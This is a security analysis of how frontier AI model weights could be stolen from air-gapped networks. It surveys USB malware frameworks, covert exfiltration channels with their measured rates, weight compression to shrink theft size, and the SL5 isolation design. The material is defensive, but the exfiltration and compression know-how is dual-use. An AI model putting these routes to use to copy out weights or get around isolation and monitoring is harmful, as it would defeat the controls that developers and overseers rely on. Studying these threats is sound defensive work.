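All of this evidence comes from tools that someone discovered, and such tools are unusually hard to discover on an air-gapped network. Antivirus companies learn about new malware partly from reports that their products send over the internet, and ESET points out that air-gapped computers send none. That is probably why ESET hasn't found parts of GoldenJackal's embassy toolset, including the program that must have run on the air-gapped side to copy the files. Some tools also leave little to find. According to Trend Micro, USB Thief runs from the drive and leaves no evidence on the computer.

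Researchers often find these tools years after they were first used. USBStealer, one of ESET's 17 frameworks, dates from 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014, SecurityWeek reports. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Dangerous new GoSerpent malware is apparently on the hunt for government secrets*, reports that GoSerpent, another spy tool, went unnoticed for about five years. Such delays make trends hard to identify. Four of the 17 frameworks came to light in the first half of 2020, which SecurityWeek took as proof of growing interest among attackers. But researchers could just as well have been looking harder, or got lucky.

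ESET lists three of the 17 frameworks only because they appear in Vault 7, a collection of CIA documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017. The documents describe the three as in operation between 2013 and 2016, but ESET has not found a sample of any of them. It seems that the United States used at least three such frameworks for years without any security company publicly reporting them.

Two of those three, Brutal Kangaroo and EZCheese, are offline frameworks. Offline frameworks may look rare mainly because they are hard to find, since they never touch an internet-connected computer with antivirus software. They are also better suited to carrying out terabytes of data. A theft of weights by USB drive could therefore easily be missing from the public record, although there is no evidence that one has happened.

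The known cases give a minimum estimate of what attackers can do. GoldenJackal and APT37 are probably much less capable than the top-priority operations that RAND's SL5 has to withstand, yet both built working tools for carrying data on other people's USB drives.

ESET advises defenders to block the methods that known malware has used before worrying about more exotic ones. It found no confirmed cases of data crossing an air gap by a covert channel such as sound or radio, only alleged ones. The advice makes sense for most organizations but is less adequate for a developer facing a top-priority operation. A well-resourced attacker who finds the USB ports blocked will look for another way out, and a covert channel would leave no infected drive for investigators to find.

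## Covert signals from isolated computers and how fast they carry data

Researchers have turned memory, screens, fans, indicator lights and power supplies into covert channels, which carry data out of an isolated computer without a network or a USB drive. Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel ran most of the experiments, but teams in China and South Korea ran some of the newer ones.

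In a typical experiment, researchers install a program on a computer, place a receiver near it, and measure how many bits arrive each second and what share of them are wrong. The program usually only has to make some component work harder and then idle, in a pattern the receiver can recognize.

### Radio

A rapidly changing electric current gives off radio waves. The connections between a computer's processor and its memory carry such currents all the time, so a program can produce a radio signal just by reading and writing memory, even on a computer with no radio hardware.

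Guri (2024), in *RAMBO*, tested this on three desktop PCs, using a software-defined radio (a receiver that does most of its work in software). The radio received 1,000 bits per second at 3 meters, with 2–4% of them wrong, and 100 bits per second at 7 meters, with no errors. Speeds of 5,000 bits per second and above mostly gave error rates over 5%. Guri describes the method as suitable for fairly brief information, such as a 4,096-bit encryption key, which takes about four seconds to send at 1,000 bits per second. But even a few errors matter in a key, and a 256-bit key sent at that speed would arrive with roughly 5 to 10 wrong bits, so the attacker would have to send it several times.

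*TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists an experiment called BitJabber that sent 100,000 to 300,000 bits per second from memory to a receiver within 3 meters. That is at least a hundred times RAMBO's speed, so RAMBO's rate is not a physical limit. At 300,000 bits per second, the 2 TB model would take about 20 months to send.

Video cables also emit radio waves, which vary with the image sent to the screen. In AirHopper, an early experiment by Guri's group, a phone with an FM radio received 100 to 480 bits per second at 7 to 22 meters. Sun and colleagues made a video cable emit signals that imitate LoRa, a long-range radio standard for sensors and similar devices. Commercial LoRa equipment decoded the signals at distances of up to 87.5 meters and at rates of up to 21,600 bits per second, but did not reach both maximums at once. The method could work with the monitor off.

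The receiver is probably the more worrying part of that result, because LoRa equipment is common and some of it forwards whatever it receives to the internet. An attacker might not have to plant anything near the building. *AIR-FI* (2020) applied a similar idea to Wi-Fi frequencies. Its receiver was a Wi-Fi device with modified firmware, and it received only 1 to 16 bits per second, according to Sun and colleagues.

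### Magnetic fields

A processor's current also creates a magnetic field that changes with the processor's workload. In an experiment called MAGNETO, the magnetic sensor in a nearby smartphone received data at up to 5 bits per second (Choi, Jung and Yoon, *SPECTER*, 2026).

Magnetic fields are useful to attackers because they can pass through a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio. *BeatCoin* (2018), a paper on stealing keys from offline cryptocurrency wallets, says that MAGNETO and a related method, ODINI, could leak a private key in minutes even with the wallet or the phone inside such a cage.

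### Sound

Speakers can play tones too high for most people to notice. In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) used a smartwatch to receive data sent this way. At 5 bits per second, the watch received the data with few or no errors out to about 8 meters, but at 50 bits per second reception became unreliable beyond about 6 meters. Guri estimates that the wearer's torso can cut the signal by more than 30 decibels when it is between the speaker and the watch, which leaves less than a thousandth of the signal's power. Typing on a mechanical keyboard made little difference, because most of the keyboard's noise is lower in pitch than the signal.

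These distances are rough. The reported error rates are all close to multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each test sent only about 24 bits. In two of the tests at 50 bits per second, the watch received every bit incorrectly at 8 meters and every bit correctly at 9.

A computer without speakers can still send data by sound. Guri's *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) made LCD screens whine by changing the picture, which makes coils and capacitors inside the screen vibrate. A phone or laptop 2 meters away could receive 5 to 20 bits per second. Anyone looking at the screen would see a strange pattern, so an attacker would have to wait until the room was empty, or dim the pattern and accept a weaker signal. *Fansmitter* (2016) used the noise of a computer's cooling fans.

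### Light and heat

Malware can send data by blinking an indicator light faster than the eye can follow. Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2017) did this with the hard-drive activity light in *LED-it-GO* and reached up to 4,000 bits per second, depending on the receiver and its distance. That light normally flickers, so people in the room would have little reason to be suspicious. The lights on network switches and routers also work, and *xLED* (2017) reports more than 1,000 bits per second per light.

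Heat is by far the slowest channel. In *BitWhisper*, Guri (2015) ran one PC hard enough to warm the PC next to it, whose temperature sensors detected the change. This method carried 1 to 8 bits per hour over up to 40 centimeters, so a 256-bit key would take at least 32 hours. Unlike most of these channels, heat works in both directions, so an attacker could use it to send short commands into an isolated network. In one demonstration, a PC used heat to send a neighboring PC the command to fire a toy rocket.

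### Power lines and USB ports

A processor draws more current when it works harder, and the change travels down the power cable. *PowerHammer* (2018), also from Guri's group, measured this change with a sensor clamped around the cable. A desktop PC sent 1,000 bits per second this way without errors. At the electrical panel for the whole floor, where other equipment added noise, the best rate was 10 bits per second with 4.2% errors. A server measured at its own cable sent 100 bits per second without errors, but at 500 bits per second about a quarter of the bits were wrong.

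The newest experiment, from October 2026, uses the power controls of USB ports. Malware with administrator rights makes a connected phone start and stop charging, or switches a USB mouse's light on and off. Choi and colleagues measured 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second with phones and 1 bit per second with the mouse. They recommend treating it as a way to steal short secrets rather than bulk data.

| Channel | Experiment | Receiver | Distance | Bits per second | Source |
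| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radio, memory | RAMBO | Software-defined radio | 3 m; 7 m | 1,000; 100 | Guri |
| Radio, memory | BitJabber | Software-defined radio | Under 3 m | 100,000–300,000 | Sun and colleagues |
| Radio, memory | AIR-FI | Modified Wi-Fi device | Nearby | 1–16 | Sun and colleagues |
| Radio, video cable | AirHopper | Phone with FM radio | 7–22 m | 100–480 | Sun and colleagues |
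| Radio, video cable | TEMPEST-LoRa | LoRa equipment | Up to 87.5 m | Up to 21,600, at shorter range | Sun and colleagues |
| Magnetic field | MAGNETO | Phone's magnetic sensor | Nearby | Up to 5 | Choi and colleagues |
| Sound, speaker | SmartAttack | Smartwatch | About 8 m | 5 | Guri |
| Sound, screen | PIXHELL | Phone or laptop | 2 m | 5–20 | Guri |
| Light, hard drive | LED-it-GO | Camera or light sensor | In view | Up to 4,000 | Guri and colleagues |
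| Light, router | xLED | Optical sensor | In view | Over 1,000 per light | *xLED* |
| Heat | BitWhisper | Neighboring PC | Up to 40 cm | 1–8 per hour | Guri |
| Power line | PowerHammer | Clamp sensor | PC's own cable; floor's panel | 1,000; 10 | *PowerHammer* |
| USB power | SPECTER | Phone, or a view of the mouse | Plugged in; in view | 0.2–1 | Choi and colleagues |

These figures slightly overstate how fast an attacker can extract data, because some of the bits are used for timing and error checking. In PowerHammer, only 32 of every 44 bits were data.

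### What the experiments take for granted

All of these experiments start with malware already on the isolated machine. This is a reasonable assumption for a state attacker, given how Stuxnet and the USB frameworks got into air-gapped networks.

A side channel can leak data without malware. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) pointed an antenna at a gaming graphics card running a small Llama model with about a billion weights. They found radio leakage that depended on the weights, even from 100 centimeters away through glass. But to narrow down a single weight at that distance, they needed 2 million recordings and assumed they already knew seven other weights. A thief would have to repeat the computation for every weight they wanted. Horvath and colleagues suggest a shortcut for models adapted from an open one, where only a small set of weights is secret, but it does not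 help against a frontier developer's own model. They say that the long-range attack is not yet practical and that metal shielding would solve the problem.

The attacker also needs a receiver in range. In several of the experiments, this is an employee's infected phone or watch, which later sends the data out over its own connection. PowerHammer requires someone to clamp a sensor around a cable or get into an electrical panel. A ban on personal devices keeps out the phones and watches if people obey it.

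Researchers disagree somewhat about how well existing rules cover the rest. In the RAMBO paper, Guri points to NATO and US standards that keep radio receivers several meters from sensitive computers. Sun and colleagues argue that the standards for air-gapped networks mostly concern the computers' own connections and do not yet cover commercial wireless devices within about 100 meters. A zone of several meters would protect against most channels in the table, but not the one Sun and colleagues describe. A data center on a large fenced site can probably keep strangers' equipment 100 meters away, but an office in a shared building cannot.

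The test settings were also fairly quiet. BitWhisper ran in offices, and PowerHammer in a laboratory with several PCs, some network equipment and a TV. When the PC transmitting with PowerHammer also ran heavy calculations, the error rate rose dramatically. Guri found that RAMBO still worked from inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others), but warned that heavy work elsewhere on the same hardware might interrupt the signal.

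### The same signals in a hall of accelerators

None of the experiments took place in a hall where a frontier model is trained or served, so any estimate of how well these channels would work there is partly guesswork. Such a hall is noisy, and guards control who enters. It may hold thousands of accelerators, the chips that do the model's calculations, packed into metal racks and running around the clock.

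The closest evidence comes from *Bit2Watt*, a study of power grids by Ji, Pan and Xu (2026). They varied the workload of graphics processors, the most common kind of accelerator, and picked up the resulting radio noise with a nearby antenna. They received a 50-bit test message at 100 bits per second without error. The program that varied the workload needed no special privileges. This shows that accelerators can send data, but the message was very short and the experiment used laboratory workstations, not racks of servers.

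Radio from one machine's memory would have to compete with similar noise from all the machines around it. Developers should probably worry more about TEMPEST-LoRa, which transmits from video cables, in the control room than in the server hall. Most servers have no screen attached, but staff workstations do, and they may hold passwords and keys.

Sound looks like a weak channel in a server hall, because servers rarely have speakers or screens and one fan would be hard to pick out among thousands. Guri lists deliberate background noise as a defense against PIXHELL. Heat is close to irrelevant, because a machine within 40 centimeters of a server will normally belong to the same isolated network. Magnetic signals might get out of a shielded rack, but someone would have to bring a sensor near it, and the large, constantly changing currents in a rack of accelerators could mask the signal.

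Light is the exception, because electrical noise and loud fans don't affect it, and data halls are full of blinking lights. The receiver could be an existing security camera. Guri's group has used security cameras in an infrared channel called aIR-Jumper, which *PowerHammer* lists among earlier work. An ordinary camera takes perhaps 30 pictures a second, so it would probably capture no more than about 30 bits per second from each light, far less than xLED's 1,000, but it could record hundreds of lights at once. Operators can block this channel cheaply by covering the lights and keeping the cameras off any outside network.

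Power lines may deserve more attention than a rate of 10 bits per second suggests, because the cables leave the guarded area and a sensor could sit outside it. Ji and colleagues found that a computer's power supply absorbs much of the fastest fluctuations but slightly strengthens those below about 300 hertz, so any signal that reaches the building's wiring is likely to be slow. But accelerators draw much more power than the PC in PowerHammer, and many working in step would produce a much stronger signal. Nobody seems to have measured how much data such a group could send. The rack-level power meter that Ji and colleagues tested took one reading a second, which is too slow to detect a signal like theirs.

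Most published rates are for one transmitter, but an attacker who controls a whole data hall has many. Guri recorded four screens transmitting at once on different frequencies, and argues that the total rate grows with the number of screens. This works only while the receiver can tell the transmitters apart. That is easy with lights, which appear in different places in a camera's image, and much harder with radio or power lines, where the signals arrive mixed together.

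### Whether anyone uses these channels

ESET found no confirmed case of covert signals being used in the wild, which supports the view that they are little more than laboratory demonstrations. ESET's inclusion rule doesn't explain the absence, because it would have covered malware that sent data by sound or radio.

The best-known claim to the contrary is badBIOS. According to *Fansmitter*, security researchers said in 2013 that they had found malware in the wild that linked air-gapped laptops by ultrasound. The claim was still unconfirmed when ESET did its study eight years later, so badBIOS is weak evidence.

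Spies have also had little reason to use covert signals. Stealing data by either covert signal or USB drive requires malware on the isolated machine, but a USB drive carries far more data, needs no receiver near the target and isn't affected by noise. The public record is about what one would expect if covert signals worked but were seldom worth the trouble where USB drives are allowed.

States may have better tools that nobody has seen. Few organizations monitor the radio noise of their own computers, so a signal could easily go unnoticed. But the malware that sends the signal is still on the machine, and researchers who analyzed the known frameworks would probably have noticed code for sending data by sound or radio. The absence of such code is evidence about the groups that get caught, but much weaker evidence about the most capable states, whose tools are rarely found.

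Some indirect evidence suggests that states take emissions seriously. According to Sun and colleagues, the NSA and NATO set up the TEMPEST standard because they were concerned about how much computers radiate. Governments that protect their own computers this way presumably also know how to intercept emissions from other people's.

How much faster could a state be? A standard result in communication theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry data reliably:

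C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz (the range of frequencies the signal uses), and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. If the signal is as strong as the noise, C equals B. A signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise gives only about ten times that rate. A better antenna therefore helps much more with a faint signal than with a clear one. To send data hundreds of times faster, an attacker needs more bandwidth, and the sending component limits how much is available. Heat will never carry data quickly, but memory already works at very high frequencies, so future attacks may well exceed BitJabber's 300,000 bits per second.

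This debate hardly matters for keys and passwords, because even the slow channels, apart from heat and USB power, can leak 256 bits in a minute or so. A state could surely reproduce what university researchers have published, so it would be imprudent for a developer to assume that nobody will try.

The state tool on record that is most relevant to the weights themselves is COTTONMOUTH, a device that *PowerHammer* cites from the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. It was a USB connector with a hidden radio transmitter and receiver, and it exchanged data between air-gapped networks and a relay station. An attacker who can get such a device into the building does not need to make a memory chip emit a faint signal. The rates in the table do not limit the device, because a purpose-built transmitter can use as much bandwidth as ordinary Wi-Fi. Developers have to find it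 by inspecting their hardware and scanning for radio signals, or keep its signal from leaving the room.

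## How many bytes a thief must take

How long a theft takes depends on the speed of the channel and on the theft size, which is the number of bytes a thief must carry out to have a useful copy of the model:

theft size = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 ÷ compression

Dividing by 8 turns bits into bytes. Without compression, the model with 2 trillion parameters at 8 bits each comes to 2 TB.

The formula is close enough for planning when checked against Kimi K3, a large model whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, which should take up 1.4 TB. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) reports that the files take up 1.56 TB. The extra 11% is probably there because the 4-bit format also stores scaling factors and some parts of the model stay at 16 bits.

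A thief who wants the whole model must take all its parameters, even those it seldom uses. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights belong to subnetworks called experts, only a few of which process any given token. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, but the thief would need all 2.8 trillion.

The last term, compression, is easy to misuse because a compression factor means little without the starting precision. Shrinking weights from 16 bits to 1 bit is a 16-fold compression, but shrinking them from 4 bits to 1 bit is only fourfold. It is safer to ask how many bits per parameter the thief's copy must keep.

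### How far the weights compress

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that ordinary file compression shrinks weights less than it shrinks text. To make the weights much smaller, a thief has to discard some information, usually through quantization, which rounds each weight so that it needs fewer bits. Developers also use quantization to make models cheaper to run.

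Simple rounding works down to about 3 bits. In tests on mixture-of-experts models, *MC#* (2025) reports average losses of 1.3–3.3% at 3 bits, but close to 30% at 2 bits.

A thief could compress a model this far quickly. Within ten days of Kimi K3's release, QuantTrio, an outside group, had published *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a 965 GB version with its experts at about 2.5 bits per weight. The conversion takes 35–40 minutes on eight graphics processors and needs no training data, so an attacker who controlled a single AI server could probably do the same. QuantTrio checked that the compressed version loads and writes text, but published no benchmark scores.

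In January 2026, researchers published a compression method designed for stealing weights. It drops the usual requirement that a computer be able to unpack the weights quickly whenever it runs the model, because a thief can unpack them once, slowly, and then repair the damage from compression with more training.

The method divides the weights into short groups, finds a limited set of typical groups, and replaces each original group with the number of the closest typical one. With 256 typical groups of eight weights, for example, one 8-bit number replaces eight weights, so the thief takes 1 bit per weight plus a small list of the typical groups. After the theft, the thief rebuilds the model from the numbers and the list, then fine-tunes it on ordinary text.

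The researchers tested the result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Text used for repair | Bits per parameter | MMLU score | Original score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 2.03 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 1.15 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 0.58 | 48.4 | 56.5 |
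| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 3.01 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 2.26 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 1.5 | 48.5 | 70.5 |

At 1.15 bits, the small model lost only 1.6 percentage points, while an existing compression method scored 23.5 at the same size, no better than guessing. The researchers say attackers could achieve 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs", but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold, and at 0.58 bits the loss was already 8 points.

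The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points even at 1.5 bits, a gentler compression than 1.15. Its size may not be the reason, because it got only a twentieth as much repair training. The researchers suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that Llama-3-70B could shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. But they inferred that figure only from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not test whether the compressed model was still useful.

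The repair could be cheap or very expensive, depending on how much text it needs. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. Repairing a 2 trillion-parameter model with 1 billion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²² operations, or roughly a working day on a thousand modern AI chips. If the text has to grow in proportion to the model, the repair would take 10,000 chips about seven weeks. A mixture-of-experts model would need less computation, because only some of its parameters work on each token. A state that can mount a top-priority operation could probably afford either repair.

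Other work supports the idea that models remain usable at around 1 bit per parameter. *BTC-LLM* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compressed a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.8 bits per parameter, with a 3.1% loss in accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks.

But these benchmarks may make a compressed copy look better than it is. *ProQuant* (2026) reports that three earlier methods, at about 2.5 bits, lowered a model's score from 88 to about 80 on an MMLU-type test and from 95 to between 40 and 52 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A small error is more likely to ruin a long solution than to change which of four answers the model picks. The gap would probably narrow in a real theft, because *ProQuant*'s own method lost less and a thief could retrain the model after compressing it, which the three earlier methods did not do.

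Compression must also have a limit, because a model needs some space to store facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of the year an organization was founded. Even someone who can narrow it down to about 500 plausible years needs another 9 bits to pick the right one. Extreme compression would probably remove a model's obscure facts first, and a spy agency that wanted help writing malware might not need those.

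Developers can do little to increase the minimum number of bytes a thief must take. The team that designed the theft method also tried training a model so that its weights would resist compression, but this made them only 3–10% harder to compress.

On this evidence, a cautious designer might assume that a thief needs between half a bit and one bit per parameter, or 125 to 250 GB for the 2 TB model.

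### How long the transfer takes

The table applies three speeds to the 2 TB model and to some smaller targets. The middle speed is the top rate of BitJabber, the fastest published covert channel. Because the model starts at 8 bits, compressing it to 1.15 bits makes it only seven times smaller. Making it 14 times smaller would require compressing it to 0.57 bits, where the small test model lost about 8 points.

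| What the thief takes | Size | At 1,000 bits per second | At 300,000 bits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole model, 8 bits per parameter | 2 TB | 507 years | 20 months | 4.4 hours |
| Whole model, 1.15 bits (sevenfold) | 288 GB | 73 years | 3 months | 38 minutes |
| Whole model, 0.57 bits (14-fold) | 143 GB | 36 years | 6 weeks | 19 minutes |
| Large adapter | 200 MB | 19 days | 1.5 hours | 1.6 seconds |
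| Small adapter | 10 MB | 22 hours | 4.4 minutes | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 50,000 lines of code | 2 MB | 4.4 hours | 53 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.3 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |

At 1,000 bits per second, the weights' size protects them very well. Even if this model could be shrunk 160-fold, the speculative figure for Llama, the remaining 25 GB would take more than six years to transmit, and by then probably nobody would want the model.

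The weights' size protects them much less at 300,000 bits per second. Copying them out would take six weeks, a reasonable length for a spy operation, though BitJabber's receiver had to be within 3 meters. A developer who relies on size to protect against covert channels is therefore also relying on keeping strangers' receivers far from the machines.

Over a fast link, the model's size delays a thief by a few hours at most, and compression removes most of that delay. Size also doesn't stop an insider from copying the weights to a pocket-sized drive. At 100 MB per second, copying the full model takes five and a half hours, but copying the 288 GB compressed version takes 48 minutes.

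### Whether part of a model is worth stealing

If a developer interrupts a theft halfway, the value of the stolen data depends on which parts of the model the thief chose to take. A language model passes each token through its layers in order, so the first half of the layers produces no usable answer without the second half. A thief could try to train replacements for the missing layers. In the January 2026 paper, researchers took one layer from a model, fitted it into a smaller one, and got it working with little training. But relearning a complete model from scrambled layers proved much harder.

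A well-chosen part of a model can be nearly as useful to a thief as the whole. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) removed half the experts from two open mixture-of-experts models and found no detectable loss on the main coding benchmark. Almost all of the damage was to other abilities, which a state that wanted a model for writing and attacking software could accept. If the experts held nearly all of the 2 TB model's weights, half the experts would come to about 1 TB before compression.

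The thief would first have to find out which half to take. The selection method that worked best on one of Jha's models did significantly worse on the other, so the thief would need to run tests on the target model inside the developer's network, giving the developer more activity to notice. Jha also found that letting a model correct its code once, after seeing the errors, recovered all the performance lost to 2-bit quantization. A damaged copy may therefore be more useful in practice than its benchmark scores suggest.

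A thief who already has one version of a model may need much less data to update it. Developers often improve a finished model by reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that a single update changed fewer than 1% of a model's weights at 16-bit precision, because most of the changes were too small to alter the rounded values. Sending only the changes took about 100 times less data. For a 2-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, that would be about 40 GB instead of 4 TB.

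This shortcut helps less when two versions are months apart, because the many training updates between them probably add up to a difference of much more than 1%. A set of changes also fits only the exact version it came from, as *NeMo-DCR* (2026) notes about a similar system for trillion-parameter models, and a thief with a heavily compressed copy does not have that version.

### Whether models are getting smaller

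Size would stop protecting the weights if frontier models became small, and for a while they did. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, from late 2024, estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, probably about a tenth as many as GPT-4. At 1.15 bits per parameter, a 200-billion-parameter model is only 29 GB.

Epoch AI did not expect models to keep shrinking, and recent models suggest that it was right. Besides Kimi K3, the French company Mistral released Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). A reader commenting on Rinberg and colleagues' post cites Elon Musk as saying that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters and Grok 5 will have 6 trillion. The same reader notes that Anthropic referred to "multi-terabyte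 model weights" in a February 2026 risk report.

Most leading developers do not publish parameter counts, so outsiders have to estimate them. One method tests a model on obscure facts and compares its score with those of open models of known size. This gives an estimate of about 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. At the same precision, its weights would be nearly five times the size of the 2 TB example. Critics think factual recall is less closely linked to size than the method assumes.

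Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reports a finding by the market analyst Omdia that frontier models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, while models of 7 to 14 billion parameters have become more capable and more popular. The largest models may stay large while developers also build small ones that do much of the same work, and a thief can choose which to take. A 14-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter is 7 GB, and would take about two days to send at 300,000 bits per second. A developer should therefore calculate how many bytes a thief would have to take for every model worth protecting, including any small model that it trained on the answers of a large one.

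### Keys, adapters and training methods

For an attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights, the theft size drops from 2 TB to the key's 32 bytes.

Splitting the weights among several keys hardly changes the amount of data a thief must send, since even 100 keys would take only 26 seconds at 1,000 bits per second. It can still help if the keys are kept in different places. For training methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that each compartment have its own keys and key management system, so that an attacker who takes over one compartment cannot read the others. The same reasoning applies to encrypted weights.

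Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves without altering its original weights. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter is 10 to 200 MB and that a team of about 20 people using AI tools sends out 0.7 GB a day. At that rate, a thief could send out an adapter in 20 minutes to 8 hours.

An adapter can hold much of what makes a model good. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), adapters with 0.27–0.49% as many parameters as the original model reproduced the full gains of reinforcement learning on two mathematics tests. For a 2-trillion-parameter model, the same share would take up 5 to 10 GB at 8 bits per parameter, though the share usually falls as models grow.

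*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme case. Training just 13 numbers brought a model with 8 billion parameters to 91% on a test of grade-school mathematics. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, less than a 256-bit encryption key. The model must already have had most of the ability, and the training presumably helped it use what it knew.

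An adapter for a secret frontier model is useless to a thief who lacks the base model. The risk is therefore greatest for organizations that adapt an open model privately, and for developers that have already lost an earlier version of their weights.

Source code is also small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention training systems that take tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 characters per line, 50,000 lines come to 2 MB, which a covert channel could send in an afternoon. Other training methods fit in a few lines, and the researchers conclude that such methods have no natural "size defense". They found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is attention, the core mechanism of nearly all current language models, which an eavesdropper could have learned from a phone call.

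Whether stolen weights or a stolen training method would do more harm depends on the thief. Anyone with enough computers to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen method is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to train a model, but it can improve every model they train later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A thief who gained a year of such progress would in effect have about three times as much computing power.

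The most capable states have the chips and engineers to use a model's weights and the methods behind them, so they have good reason to want both. The weights can also reveal some of those methods. To protect the most sensitive methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' highest security level includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

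## Where to draw the boundary around the weights

A developer isolating its weights has to decide which machines go inside the boundary. If only the machines that hold the weights are inside, researchers have to work from outside and wait for results. Putting everything the researchers use inside means that hundreds of people and a great deal of software share a network with the weights. The SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues first issued in March 2026, is the most detailed public design for such a network. It uses two boundaries, a wide one around the researchers' systems and a narrow one around the weights.

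The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of security engineers from AI developers, data center operators and government specialists. The group aims to let US developers activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Contributors to the standard include OpenAI's head of security and a former NSA cybersecurity director, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. Version 0.1 covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The design is still largely a plan. MATS, a research training program that the task force's leader once attended, reports that the team is prototyping mock data centers with frontier developers.

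Thiergart and colleagues mainly had in mind a developer whose models do much of its AI research. They expect such models to be worth more for internal research than for sales to customers, so nothing on the network is open to the public.

### The outer network

The outer network has no connection to any external network. Researchers develop and train models on it, and the company uses those models there. It can still cover several data centers and offices, connected by encrypted lines. The standard's example of an office location is San Francisco.

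The long-distance lines exist largely because of where engineers are willing to live. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that getting frontier engineers to move to the desert, next to the data centers, would be "extremely hard to pull off". The same talk argued that complexity gives attackers more to attack, so a developer aiming for SL5 has to simplify its systems radically. Long-distance lines add complexity. A single guarded campus would need none of them and would be the safer design if engineers were willing to move there.

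Every room with access to the outer network must meet an adapted version of the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The rooms have no windows unless a safety code requires them, no wireless devices, no cameras or microphones, and interlocking double doors at every entrance. Shielding keeps radio signals in. At least two authorized people must be present at all times, and only staff with the highest of five levels of vetting may be there without an escort.

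The escort rule looks burdensome. The top level is meant for custodians of the weights, but a researcher in San Francisco who never touches the weights would also need it, or an escort who has it. A developer with hundreds of researchers would have to vet most of them as custodians, keep many of them off the network, or relax the rule for offices.

Once inside, people can work fairly fast. They can try out code that has not passed a full human review, and AI models can write and run their own experiments in confined environments (physical or virtual machines with few privileges). This helps research, but the outer network will hold a lot of code that no one has fully reviewed, and a state has a fair chance of getting malware onto it. The network also holds source code and training methods, which are small enough to leak through almost any channel, so the design protects methods less well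 than weights.

### Two encryptors on every line between sites

Where a line leaves a site, the data passes through two encryptors made by different companies, and the second encrypts the output of the first. An attacker with access to the cable has to defeat both to read the data or to reach a computer with malicious traffic. The NSA calls this the Rule of Two and uses it in a program for protecting classified data with commercial products.

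If an attacker had a 10% chance of knowing a usable flaw in each encryptor, the chance of knowing one in both would be 1%, but only if the flaws were unrelated. The standard defines different suppliers as different manufacturers, but two manufacturers can buy the same chip or build on the same code library, so their products could share a flaw. A second encryptor also adds little if the same administrator manages both. A careful buyer would ask what each encryptor contains and have separate teams manage them.

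Each encryptor must meet at least Level 3, the second-highest level, of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. The NSA certifies devices to a higher standard, called Type 1, but only the government and its contractors can get these devices. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that Type 1 may be preferable if the government cooperates, and are unsure whether Level 3 is enough against a state. They also have not settled how to provide backups. An encryptor should fail closed, so that a fault blocks all traffic instead of letting it through unencrypted. With two encryptors in a row, a fault in either one cuts off the site, and a careless backup line could bypass both.

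Encryption hides a message's contents, but not its length or when it was sent. Malware on the outer network could vary the length or timing of its messages to signal to an accomplice, who could tap the cable and read the signal without breaking the encryption. A line that carries 100,000 packets a second could in principle leak 100,000 bits a second this way, at one bit per packet. That is faster than most covert channels researchers have demonstrated, and the accomplice can be hundreds of kilometers away. The usual remedy is to keep the line full at all times with packets of equal length, using dummy data to fill the gaps.

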